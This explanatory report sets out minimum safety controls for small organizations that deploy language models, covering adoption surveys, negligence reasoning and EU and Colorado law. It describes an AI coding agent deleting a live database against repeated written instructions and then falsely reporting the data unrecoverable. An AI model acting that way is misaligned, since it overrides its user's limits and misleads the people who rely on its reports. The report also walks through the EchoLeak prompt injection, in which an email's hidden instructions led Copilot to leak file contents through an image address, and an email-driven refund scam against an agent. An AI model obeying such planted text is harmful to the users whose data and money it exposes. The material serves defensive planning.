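# Minimum Safety Requirements for Small Organizations That Deploy Language Models

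## What small organizations run and what goes wrong

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. Training on very large amounts of writing has made these programs good enough to draft letters, answer customers and operate other software, and small firms, charities and public bodies now use them for all three. Minimum safety requirements are the few measures that every such organization should have in place to keep wrong or manipulated outputs from harming anyone's finances, privacy or health. An organization with a dozen employees buys much the same models as a large company, but it usually lacks the safety staff, lawyers and test teams that a large company can pay to work out its own measures.

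A *deployer* is an organization that uses an AI system in its work. The *vendor* is the company that sells it the model or the finished product. A *control* is a specific measure that prevents, limits or reveals a failure, such as a cap on refunds. The *minimum baseline* is the set of controls that every deployer of a given kind of use should have.

### How a product built on a language model works

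Few small organizations train or host a language model themselves. Most use one that a laboratory such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains and runs. Often a second company builds a product around the model, such as a chat window for websites, and sells it by subscription. The small organization chooses settings, uploads documents and switches the product on.

Suppose a tenant asks a property manager's chatbot, "My boiler is broken, can I get money back?" Before the model runs, ordinary software assembles one long text. The text begins with the system prompt, the written instructions in which the vendor and the deployer have set the tone, the permitted subjects and the limits. In a step called retrieval, the software then searches the firm's own documents and copies in passages that seem to match the question, perhaps a page of the repairs policy. Finally, it adds the earlier messages of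 the conversation and then the tenant's question. The model receives the whole text and generates a reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it.

A model can only reply unless someone connects tools to it. The text given to the model then also describes the available actions, such as sending an email or issuing a refund. The model may generate a short structured request instead of an answer, for example to refund a certain sum to a certain tenant. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again. This loop can repeat many times before a person sees anything.

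Much of what goes wrong later follows from this design. The model generates a likely reply, and unless someone builds a check, nothing compares that reply with the repairs policy before the tenant sees it. The deployer's instructions and the outsider's message also reach the model as one text. Vendors train their models to give the deployer's instructions more weight, which helps but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them over the outsider's message. The software that carries out refunds is separate from the model, so a refund cap set there applies regardless of what the model generates.

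### A property manager with three uses

Take an invented firm of 12 people that manages rented flats for their owners. It uses language models in three ways.

The firm's employees use a *staff assistant*, a model whose output they read before using it, to draft letters and summarize leases. Tenants are most at risk, since one may receive a letter with the wrong notice period because the employee who signed it was in a hurry. An employee can also harm tenants by pasting their payment history into a tool the firm never approved.

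A *customer chatbot* runs on the organization's website and answers outsiders directly, but it cannot change records or spend money. One small utilities or production business interviewed by British government researchers had a restricted chatbot of this kind, which it described as "like talking to our website". No employee sees the answers before tenants and applicants act on them, even when a tenant asks about a smell of gas at midnight and needs the right answer immediately.

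The third system is an *agent*, a model that can act through tools. It reads the shared mailbox, books repairs and issues small refunds. Its mistakes can cost the firm money, leave a flat without heating, send a plumber to the wrong address or charge an owner for work nobody needed. It also reads messages from anyone who knows the mailbox's address.

### How many small organizations use AI, and how many have rules for it

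In most official surveys, about one in five small firms use AI, and the share is rising. The largest is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks 200,000 businesses every two weeks whether each has used AI "in any of its business functions" in the previous two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to 4 October 2026 and found that 22.1% of firms with 10 to 19 employees, the property manager's size class, used AI, as did 23.3% of firms with one to four.

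Comparisons with earlier years are misleading because the U.S. Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. The old question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Under that wording, between 7% and 13% of firms in every size class reported using AI in September 2025. Under the new wording, the Bureau found no significant change among firms with fewer than 20 employees between December 2025 and May 2026, so the growth among them is recent. Later results may also be hard to compare, because the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" since 19 October 2026, following an executive order.

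In the European Union, 20% of businesses used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). That figure excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, and AI use differs sharply by firm size. *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026) gives the German figures. Ireland's national statistics office, the CSO, publishes its own, as does the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia in *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026). The 2025 figures are also quickly becoming outdated. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 percentage points in one year.

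The British figures are the most useful here because they include both the smallest firms and charities. For the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), interviewers questioned 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* describes a random probability sample meant to represent organizations of all sizes. In the survey, 21% of businesses and 18% of charities said they had adopted some AI tools.

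| Country and period | Smaller organizations using AI | Large organizations using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, six surveys to October 2026 | 22.1% (10–19 employees) | 40.7% (250 or more) | Willison |
| United Kingdom, August–December 2025 | 21% (businesses of all sizes, most of them very small) | 45% | DSIT |
| Germany, 2025 | 23.1% (10–49 employees) | 57.0% | *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* |
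| Ireland, 2025 | 17.2% | 57.7% | CSO |
| Latvia, 2026 | 15.3% | 62.9% | Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia |

Some surveys report much higher numbers. InsuranceNewsNet's *HSB Introduces AI Liability Insurance for Small Businesses* reports that 74% of small and medium businesses use "AI programs", based on a survey by the insurer HSB. HSB sells AI liability cover to these firms, so it has an interest in a high figure, and the official surveys deserve more weight. A survey's wording and coverage can also change the result a lot. The figure was 42% in a Eurobarometer poll of October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), but that poll included mid-sized companies and asked about AI together with "algorithmic management", meaning digital systems that help managers organize work. Customer service was the most common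 use, at 47% of the users.

The official figures probably also miss employees who use a chatbot on their own initiative. The US census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that around the start of 2026, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, but in 23% of firms workers used it for their tasks, sometimes without formal adoption by the firm. So some of the 45% of British businesses that called AI "not relevant" to them may well have employees who paste customer emails into a chatbot.

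DSIT asked businesses that were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it whether they had security practices for its risks. Only 24% did, and 31% had no plans for any. Among charities the figures were 27% and 28%. These results look a little worse than they are because they include organizations that had not started using AI, but a rough calculation shows the effect is limited. The group was 31% of all businesses, so the 24% with security practices were about 7% of all businesses. Even if all of them were already using AI, they would be about a third of the 21% of businesses that had adopted it, so at least six in ten British businesses with AI tools had no security practices for them. The question also covered only security, so a firm could answer yes without ever having checked whether its chatbot's answers are right.

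### Five kinds of failure

The most familiar failure is a wrong answer that someone relies on. In September 2025 a California appeal court decided *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were made up. The lawyer had written a draft, had ChatGPT improve it, and filed the result without reading it through. The court fined him $10,000. He had filed the brief in 2023, and newer models that search before they answer invent fewer sources, but courts have kept finding such filings. When Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford reviewed more than a hundred US cases in 2025, about nine in ten of the law firms were solo or small practices. A big firm is more likely to have a second person who checks the citations. No one checks a customer chatbot's answers before customers see them, and the deployer may still have to pay for a mistake, as Air Canada did in 2024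 after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about a fare.

Workers can leak personal data by entering it into a chatbot, even when there is no attacker and the tool works as designed. In March 2025 a contractor for the Reconstruction Authority of New South Wales, an Australian public body, uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT without permission. It had more than 12,000 rows and included names, addresses and some health information of people who had applied to a housing programme after floods. The authority estimated that up to 3,000 people could be affected. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority described a smaller case, in which an employee of a family doctor's practice had entered patients' medical data into a chatbot against the practice's rules. The property manager runs the same risk each time an employee wants a quick summary of a tenant's file.

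*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions instead of the deployer's. It can arrive in any *untrusted text*, meaning any input an outsider could have written, such as emails, web pages and uploaded files. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security published a working example, EchoLeak, against Microsoft 365 Copilot, a staff assistant that many small offices can buy with their email. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions. Days later the employee asks Copilot a question, and retrieval copies the email into the assembled text because it seems relevant. Copilot then follows the instructions and puts confidential details from the employee's files in the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, it sends those details to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

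Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had harmed no customers, so EchoLeak shows that such attacks are possible but not how often they happen. A small deployer could not have seen or fixed the flaw. The property manager's agent is more exposed than Copilot was because it reads email from strangers all day and can pay out money. An attacker might only need to send an email asking for a refund to a new bank account.

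An agent can also do damage with no outsider involved. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a small company that runs a community and events for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had repeatedly told the agent in writing to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on some 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried and succeeded. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, so that the agent could no longer reach live data while building an application. This protection does not depend on the model following instructions, as Lemkin's written ban did.

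The last kind is harm to a vulnerable user. The best-known case from a small organization dates from May 2023, when the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, withdrew its chatbot Tessa after users showed that it had recommended counting calories and cutting 500 to 1,000 a day. That advice is dangerous to someone with an eating disorder, although it would seem ordinary in a diet magazine. Researchers had built Tessa with pre-written answers. According to the charity's chief executive, the company that hosted it had added generated answers without the charity's knowledge. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a vendor can still change a product after the deployer has tested it. Vulnerable people also use chatbots on harmless subjects. A chatbot for boiler repairs will sooner or later get a message from a tenant in despair over an eviction notice.

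### What small size changes

Small organizations rarely have a specialist in charge of security. DSIT's interviewers asked for the person most responsible for cyber security, and in firms with fewer than ten employees, only 3% of those people held an IT role. Most were the owner, the chief executive or another senior manager. In firms with 10 to 49 employees, the most common role was office manager, at 26%. Many firms have an outside security provider, including 44% of those with fewer than ten employees and 64% of those with 10 to 49. Advice about AI could reach many of these organizations through their existing contractors.

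Small organizations also have little say over what they buy. Only 12% of the smallest firms and 22% of those in the next size class formally review the security risks of their direct suppliers, compared with 48% of large businesses. Even a review would not always change much. One medium-sized wholesale or retail company told interviewers that its new customer database did not support multi-factor authentication, a second login step that protects an account if its password leaks. The company raised the problem during the rollout but adopted the product anyway. A firm of 12 people can expect no better, so a requirement that depends on a vendor changing its contract or product for one small customer will mostly fail.

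One person often holds several roles. At the property management company, the office manager might write the chatbot's instructions, test them, answer complaints and approve the agent's refunds. Her work then lacks the second reviewer that large organizations rely on, and the controls stop when she goes on holiday.

News spreads quickly in a small organization. An employee who hears from an angry tenant that the chatbot promised a rent reduction sits a few metres from the owner, who can have it switched off within hours. A list of the firm's AI tools fits on one page, and a single staff meeting reaches everyone who might paste a lease into the wrong AI tool. None of this needs a committee, but someone who knows how to turn the chatbot off has to be in the office that day. In the British survey, only 21% of the smallest firms had a formal plan for responding to security incidents.

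## How to decide whether a requirement belongs in the minimum

A requirement is *defensible* if the owner of the property management company can justify it to herself, to a tenant who lost money because of the agent, and to a judge. She has 12 salaries to pay, so she first needs to be convinced that the requirement is worth its cost. She may later have to explain to the tenant, and perhaps to the judge, why the firm did no more.

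*Five Key Considerations for Defensible and Reasonable Risk and Security*, published by ISACA, an association of IT auditors, says an organization should be able to show that its controls match the threats that matter most to it. That favours a short list of requirements. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says most AI guidance assumes an organization with abundant resources, and that small firms may respond by adopting AI without adequate protection. Each weak requirement also takes hours that an office manager could spend on a strong one.

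### Five tests

A requirement belongs in the minimum baseline if it passes all of these tests:

1. **It prevents or limits a likely or grave failure.** Wrong answers about rent are likely. A wrong answer about a gas leak is rare but could kill someone.
2. **The deployer has the power to do it.** A small firm can choose settings, accounts and connected tools, but it can't retrain the model or repair the vendor's software.
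3. **A non-specialist can carry it out.** In most small firms that means the owner or the office manager, with written instructions.
4. **Someone can check that the firm did it.** An outsider should be able to look at a setting, a record or the result of a trial, much as Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies basic computer security.
5. **Its cost is proportionate to the harm it prevents.** Cost includes staff time and any service that customers lose.

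There is also a legal reason to check that controls are carried out well. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021), written by a group of mostly American lawyers, proposes a test for whether an organization protected personal data reasonably. Under this test, having a good plan would not protect a firm that carried it out badly.

A measure that fails one of the tests can still be a good idea for a particular firm. It just shouldn't bind everyone.

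### A refund cap, a security test and an ethics policy

A refund cap easily qualifies for the minimum. Without one, a malicious message or a misreading could empty an account. CSET advises small organizations to restrict the actions a system can perform, and a cap in the payment software does this whatever the model generates. The office manager can set the cap herself or, if the product has no such setting, give the agent a separate account with little money in it. To check the cap, she submits a refund above the limit and sees whether the software refuses it.

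She needs both a per-refund limit and a daily limit. With a limit of $50 per refund and no daily limit, an attacker who gets 200 refunds approved takes $10,000. A daily limit of $300 caps the loss at $300 until somebody checks the account the next morning. Setup takes a few minutes, employees will spend some time approving larger refunds, and a few tenants will wait until Monday for their money.

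An independent security test is a harder case, but it doesn't belong in the minimum for most small uses. The firm pays a specialist to attack its system and report the weaknesses, which can uncover serious flaws. But with a staff assistant or a simple customer chatbot, many of those flaws will, like EchoLeak, be in the vendor's product, where the firm can't fix them. The office manager also can't judge whether the tester was thorough, and the report starts to go out of date as soon as the vendor updates the product. The test can also cost thousands of dollars.

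It makes more sense for the vendor to pay a specialist to attack the system once and show the result to all its customers than for each customer to pay for its own test. CSET recommends that small organizations look at how the provider tested its system, but also that they run their own tests and consider outside help. Simple trials by the firm's own staff cost much less than a specialist's attack, so they can belong in the minimum even when the attack does not. A clinic whose agent can read patient records and send messages should probably still pay for a specialist's attack, because a single flaw could expose every patient's records.

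The written AI ethics policy has the opposite problem, since it costs almost nothing but may change little. The owner can download two pages about fairness, transparency and respect, sign them and file them away. Anyone can check that the document exists, but it is hard to check whether an employee complied with "fairness". In 2018 Andrew McNamara and two colleagues gave software students and professional developers work-related ethical dilemmas. Telling some participants to consider a professional code of ethics had no observable effect on their decisions. This is only indirect evidence, because the experiment concerned software developers and not office staff using AI.

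The short acceptable-use policy that CSET recommends is more useful if it is specific. An employee who is told "Use only these two tools, and never enter a tenant's bank details or health information" knows exactly when she is breaking the rule. She may break it anyway, as the employee of the Dutch doctor's practice did, so the policy works best alongside an approved tool that is as convenient as the forbidden one.

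### How much care is enough

The law of negligence has a well-known test for judging whether a cost is proportionate. *Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the careless party owed that care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison of costs.

The case was about a barge, the *Anna C*, in New York Harbor. On 3 January 1944 its attendant went ashore at five in the afternoon. The next day a tug's crew adjusted the barge's mooring lines while moving other vessels, and at about two o'clock it drifted off with five other barges. A tanker's propeller broke a hole in its hull, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame.

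Hand reasoned that an owner's duty depends on three quantities. P is the probability that the barge breaks away, L is the size of the resulting injury, and B is the burden of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

Hand applied the formula without numbers. He noted that the danger grows in a storm or a crowded harbour, but also that a bargee must be free to leave the barge at times. The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse, and reduced what the owner could recover. It left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night.

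*Operational Agency* (2026) counts content filters, guardrails and human oversight among the precautions that make up B for a language model. Suppose the property manager's agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a $40,000 loss, perhaps because an attacker obtains refunds and tenants' bank details. The expected loss is 0.05 × $40,000 = $2,000 a year. Few controls remove a risk completely, so the Sedona lawyers compare the expected loss before and after adding one. A control that removes 60% of the risk lowers the expected loss from $2,000 to $800, so it is worth $1,200 a year. The firm therefore owes its tenants this control if it costs $600 a year, but not if it costs $6,000.

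Losses to outsiders count in full. Hand wrote of the danger a drifting barge poses "to those about her", and the Sedona lawyers include harm to everyone the missing control affects. Including these losses can change the decision. Suppose only $10,000 of the $40,000 loss would fall on the firm and the rest on tenants and flat owners. If the firm counted only its own losses, the control would be worth 0.05 × $10,000 × 0.6 = $300 a year, and the owner would turn down the $600 control. She would save money by leaving her tenants with most of the risk, which negligence law is supposed to discourage.

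P is the formula's weak point. Nobody has good figures for how often a small firm's agent pays the wrong person, and the 5% above is invented. The Sedona lawyers concede that a cynic would accuse courts of picking whatever probability gives the result they want, but the lawyers think established methods of estimating security risks can help. In a 1949 case, Hand himself acknowledged the formula's "inherent uncertainties" but still found it useful for identifying which factor decides a case.

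The owner can instead calculate how high P must be for each control to pay for itself. The $600 control pays for itself if P is above $600 ÷ ($40,000 × 0.6), or 2.5% a year. The $6,000 control needs a P above 25%. Whether P is actually 4% or 15%, she should buy the first control and skip the second. The result also depends on the estimate of effectiveness. If the $600 control removes only 30% of the risk, its break-even point rises to 5%, and the decision could go either way.

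An organization can decide with less calculation when the possible harm is very grave. In 1966 the Privy Council in London decided an Australian appeal about a ship that had spilled oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil was unlikely to catch fire, but it did. The judges found the ship's operator liable because a reasonable person would not ignore even a small risk of such serious damage when stopping the spill was easy and cost nothing. By the same reasoning, a tenants' chatbot should show the gas emergency number whenever someone mentions a smell of gas, even if nobody can say how often that will happen.

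*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis to treat an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all the people and AI systems doing the same task. This standard avoids having to find out why a model failed. But a firm of 12 can't measure the average harm done by receptionists and rival chatbots, so it can't use the standard to choose its controls. It can at least make a rough guess with Hand's formula.

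Judges have applied these ideas to AI in only a few cases so far. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a non-binding statement on how English law would probably treat harm from AI. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce suggests that when a chatbot gives false information, a court should focus on careless decisions in its design, testing and deployment. The taskforce also thinks a deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the deployer should have prevented the misuse. An agent that pays strangers without limit might well fall under that exception.

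The formula determines what a firm owes in its own circumstances, but a minimum has to suit nearly every firm with the same kind of use. A control in the minimum should therefore be worth its cost even for lower-risk firms. A firm whose agent can issue $5,000 refunds will owe more than the minimum, and meeting the minimum won't necessarily protect it in court.

### When a whole trade has bad habits

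A business owner might object that no other property manager she knows has a refund cap. Hand dealt with this defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. A weather station had broadcast warnings by radio, and the masters of four other tows had taken shelter. The masters of the two tugs never heard the warnings because their personal radios were broken.

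Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios. The tugs' owner could fairly say that most of the trade did without them, but it still lost. Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and that courts decide in the end what care requires. He added that the case involved no real custom, since some tugs had radios and others did not. American courts still rely on the decision. The case-law database Go Syfert lists a 2023 citation from Wisconsin.

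Small deployers are in much the same position as the tug owners. Most British businesses with AI tools had no security practices for them in 2025, so following common practice is a poor defence. But Hand didn't expect tug owners to buy every new invention. He stressed that an adequate radio was cheap, reasonably reliable if maintained, and gave great protection. A refund cap fits that description, but an experimental prompt injection detector that needs an engineer to run it does not.

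The Sedona lawyers still give common practice some weight. They would expect a firm to justify leaving out a precaution that most of its industry takes, but following common practice would only help the firm's case, not settle it. As good practices spread among deployers, it will therefore become harder to defend a firm without them.

The owner may therefore learn what was reasonable only when a court decides, after the harm. A regulator's order can also be too vague to follow. In 2018 a US appeals court overturned a Federal Trade Commission order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to have "reasonable" data security. The order did not specify any measures or a standard, so the company could not have known how to comply. A published minimum with specific controls would let owners know in advance at least part of what counts as reasonable.

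### Headcount or use

Lawmakers often exempt small organizations based on headcount. Colorado's 2024 AI act exempted some deployers with fewer than 50 employees from several duties. The alternative is to base duties on use, so that anyone who runs an agent with access to money has the same basic duties, regardless of the firm's size.

The case for exemptions starts with fixed costs. Reading a rule, choosing a product and writing instructions take about as long in a firm of three as in a firm of 300, but the small firm has far less revenue to pay for them. The law professor Steven Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?* (2004), turned this into a simple model. A rule has a fixed cost F, plus a cost *a* for each unit of regulated activity, and it brings a benefit *b* for each unit. Applying it does more harm than good when

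size < F ÷ (b − a)

Suppose a rule on email agents costs $500 a year plus 5 cents per message, and prevents 30 cents of harm per message. The net saving is 25 cents per message, so the threshold is $500 ÷ $0.25, or 2,000 messages a year. Below that, the rule costs more than it saves.

This example measures size by the number of messages rather than by headcount. Bradford argues that regulators should generally measure size by whatever makes a rule more valuable, such as hours worked for a minimum wage or the quantity of pollutants for an environmental rule. Headcount is a reasonable substitute only if it tracks the harm. With agents it often won't, because organizations buy them to handle more work with fewer people. A three-person firm whose agent answers 20,000 emails a year is at ten times the threshold, while the rule doesn't apply to a 200-person company that only uses a staff assistant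 to draft letters.

Another law professor, Richard Pierce, went further and argued that small businesses cause a disproportionate share of the harm that regulation is meant to prevent. Bradford replied that even then some firms would be too small for a rule to be worthwhile, though the threshold would move. He also acknowledged that exemptions have costs. Regulators have to enforce the threshold, firms have to find out whether they are exempt, and some may stay small to avoid the rule. Once he included these costs, his case for exemptions became much less certain.

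One advantage of headcount is that every owner knows it. How an organization uses a model is harder to determine and can change overnight, for example when a vendor's update lets a customer chatbot issue refunds. A rule based on use therefore has to rely on questions an owner can answer, such as whether the system can send messages, change records or spend money without a person's approval.

On balance, an organization's duties should depend on how it uses the model, as long as the fixed cost of the minimum stays low. *Measuring the Impact of Regulation on Small Firms* (2014) notes that although fixed costs weigh more on small firms, a rule's total cost may be too small to call for special treatment. A refund cap is one such rule. Vendors can lower its cost further by shipping products with the cap already on, which spreads the work over all their customers. Bradford gives a similar example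 from pensions, where small firms could buy standardized plans for less than individually designed ones. The total cost of all the controls is a separate matter, because several cheap requirements can still add up to a lot for an organization of three people.

Some firms will say they can't afford even this. Under the Sedona test, a lack of money does not directly excuse a firm, though a court could consider what the public would lose if a valuable service closed. Bradford answers that a rule costs a firm whatever its cheapest response costs. For the property manager, the cheapest response may be to switch off the agent's access to refunds and have an employee approve them, as she did before.

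## What the law already requires of a small deployer

Statutes on AI, personal data and consumer protection set some duties before any harm occurs, unlike negligence law, and most of these duties apply to a firm of 12 people as well as to a bank. The owner of the property management company can find out which duties apply by asking where the people affected by a system live, what the system does, and whose name it carries. She then has to ask whether it influences a *consequential decision*, meaning a decision about a person's job, housing, credit, education, health care or similar interest.

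The first thing to check is location, because it can rule out a whole statute. The EU's AI Act applies to deployers based in the EU, and to those elsewhere if people use their system's output in the EU. A London office that manages flats in Dublin therefore has to comply. Colorado's AI law applies to anyone who does business in that state. A firm whose tenants all live in Britain falls outside both laws, but it still has to follow data protection, consumer and negligence law.

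How much the law requires of a firm depends on what its system does. Few AI-specific rules apply to a system that drafts letters. One that talks to people outside the firm has to disclose that it is an AI, and one that screens applicants for jobs or housing can bring the heaviest duties. Whether those duties fall on the firm or its vendor depends partly on whose name is on the product.

### When a small firm becomes a provider

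The AI Act places heavier duties on *providers* than on deployers. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under their own name or trademark. Putting a system into service includes using it oneself, so a company that has never sold software can be a provider.

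If the property manager subscribes to a finished chatbot, the vendor that developed it is the provider and the firm is only a deployer. If the firm instead pays a freelancer to connect a bought model to its repairs policy, and puts the result on its website under its own name, the firm becomes the chatbot's provider because it has had a system developed and put it into service. The laboratory that trained the model keeps its duties for the model, but the 12-person firm is responsible for the provider's duties for the chatbot.

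A vendor's chatbot with the firm's logo on it is harder to classify. The logo alone shouldn't make the firm a provider of an ordinary chatbot, because the definition also requires that the firm developed the system or had it developed. Heavy customization could change that. The simplest precaution is to have the vendor confirm in the contract that it is the provider. For uses that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as hiring, a firm can become the provider just by putting its name on someone else's product.

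### What the AI Act requires now

The Act has applied in stages since February 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed several of its duties and dates in July 2026.

One of the softened duties, in Article 4, concerns *AI literacy*, which means knowing enough about an AI system to use it sensibly. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had enough of it. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. The European Parliament and Council explained that the stricter duty had burdened smaller enterprises in particular. For the property manager, a staff meeting about what the chatbot gets wrong and what nobody may paste into it would probably be enough. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, advises businesses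 to keep records of such measures. The Act's list of fines leaves out Article 4, so any penalty depends on national law.

Article 5 bans certain AI practices. Most small deployers will never engage in them, but an office could break two of the bans without realising it. An employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their voices or faces, except for medical or safety reasons, and some call-recording products offer this feature. The Act also bans using AI to score people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. Since 2 December 2026, it has also banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and realistic AI-generated intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A deployer breaks these new bans only by using a system for that purpose, so a firm isn't liable merely because its image tool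 has weak safeguards.

For chatbots, the most important part of the EU AI Act is Article 50, on disclosure, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* explains which duties fall on providers and which on deployers. Providers must design a system so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also add machine-readable marks that identify generated content as AI-made. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorization, and must disclose deepfakes and AI-written texts on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed.

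If the property manager buys a finished chatbot, Article 50 requires the vendor, not the firm, to disclose that it is an AI, although it would be foolish for the firm to hide the vendor's notice. If the firm had the chatbot built, the firm has the duty to disclose. The deepfake rule can also affect a letting business, because the Act's definition covers places and objects as well as people. An AI-altered photograph that shows a flat with a kitchen it doesn't have could easily qualify as a deepfake, and the firm would then have to label it.

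Marking text is difficult for a small provider, because a freelancer who connects a website to a bought model has little control over how the model generates words and has to rely on marks that the vendor adds. The grace period for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 ended on 2 December. A firm that had its own chatbot built should ask the model vendor whether the output carries a mark and whether the website removes it. Vendors that don't follow the code of practice on marking must show that their own method works equally well.

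The Commission's guidelines also cover agents. According to the law firm William Fry, a provider that can't tell whether its agent will deal with people should make the agent disclose that it is an AI wherever such contact is reasonably foreseeable. The property manager's agent writes to tenants and plumbers every day, so it should disclose in its emails that it is an AI.

These guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, covered only the content and put off formal adoption until translations were ready. The Commission's page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, now offers translations and describes the guidelines as adopted. The duties in Article 50 applied from August regardless of the guidelines'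 status, and national market surveillance authorities enforce them against most small firms.

### High-risk uses from December 2027

The Act's heaviest duties concern *high-risk* systems, which include those for uses listed in its Annex III. Of these uses, hiring is the most likely to arise in a small firm. If the property manager bought a product that filters applications for an office job, Article 26 would require the firm to follow the provider's instructions and assign a competent person to oversee the system, with the authority to overrule it. The firm would also have to monitor the system, report serious incidents, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants about its use.

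Lawmakers have postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Even after that date, the high-risk duties won't apply to a type of system that was already on the market, unless its design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A small employer could therefore keep using a 2026 hiring product for years without any Article 26 duties. However, vendors often change language model products, and at some point an update will count as significant.

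A firm takes a much bigger risk if it uses a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. An office manager who pastes 60 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five might therefore make her employer responsible for a risk management system, technical documentation and a formal conformity assessment. The original vendor has to help the new provider with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. For a firm of 12, these duties would be far more work than reading the CVs, so from December 2027 it should either buy a product made for hiring or have staff review the applications themselves.

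### What relief small firms get

The AI Act has no general exemption for small firms. It uses the EU's usual definition of small and medium-sized enterprises, which requires fewer than 250 employees and sets limits on turnover or assets. The definition generally excludes organizations that public bodies control, so a small public agency may get none of this relief. After the 2026 amendment, a qualifying firm gets the following:

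- A provider of a high-risk system can submit its technical documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission has to create.
- It can also set up a quality management system in proportion to its size, with certain elements in a simplified form. Before the amendment only microenterprises could simplify, and the option still excludes firms with partner or linked enterprises.
- Small firms have priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where developers test a system under an authority's supervision.
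- National authorities must take a small firm's interests and economic viability into account when they set penalties, and the maximum fine is lower.

Only the last of these helps a deployer, or a provider of an ordinary chatbot, very much. The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. If the property manager's turnover is €1.2 million, its maximum fine is 0.03 × €1.2 million = €36,000. For a banned practice, the maximum is 7% of turnover, or €84,000. These are still serious sums for a firm with 12 salaries to pay, but an authority can impose a smaller fine or issue a warning instead.

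White & Case notes that the simplified route keeps many of the substantive requirements, and this seems accurate for providers. Deployers benefited mostly from the delay to the high-risk rules and the softer AI literacy duty, both of which also apply to larger firms.

### Colorado from January 2027

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act before it took effect. The act was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The attorney general also said he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

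The duties begin on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the law. The attorney general has until the same day to adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review, so firms may have very little time to study the final rules. An owner with tenants in Colorado should still prepare for January, since the statute already contains the main duties.

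The new law applies to technology that processes personal data and *materially influences* a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The law covers decisions about education, employment, home leases and purchases, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It defines a "deployer" as someone doing business in Colorado who uses technology in this way, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

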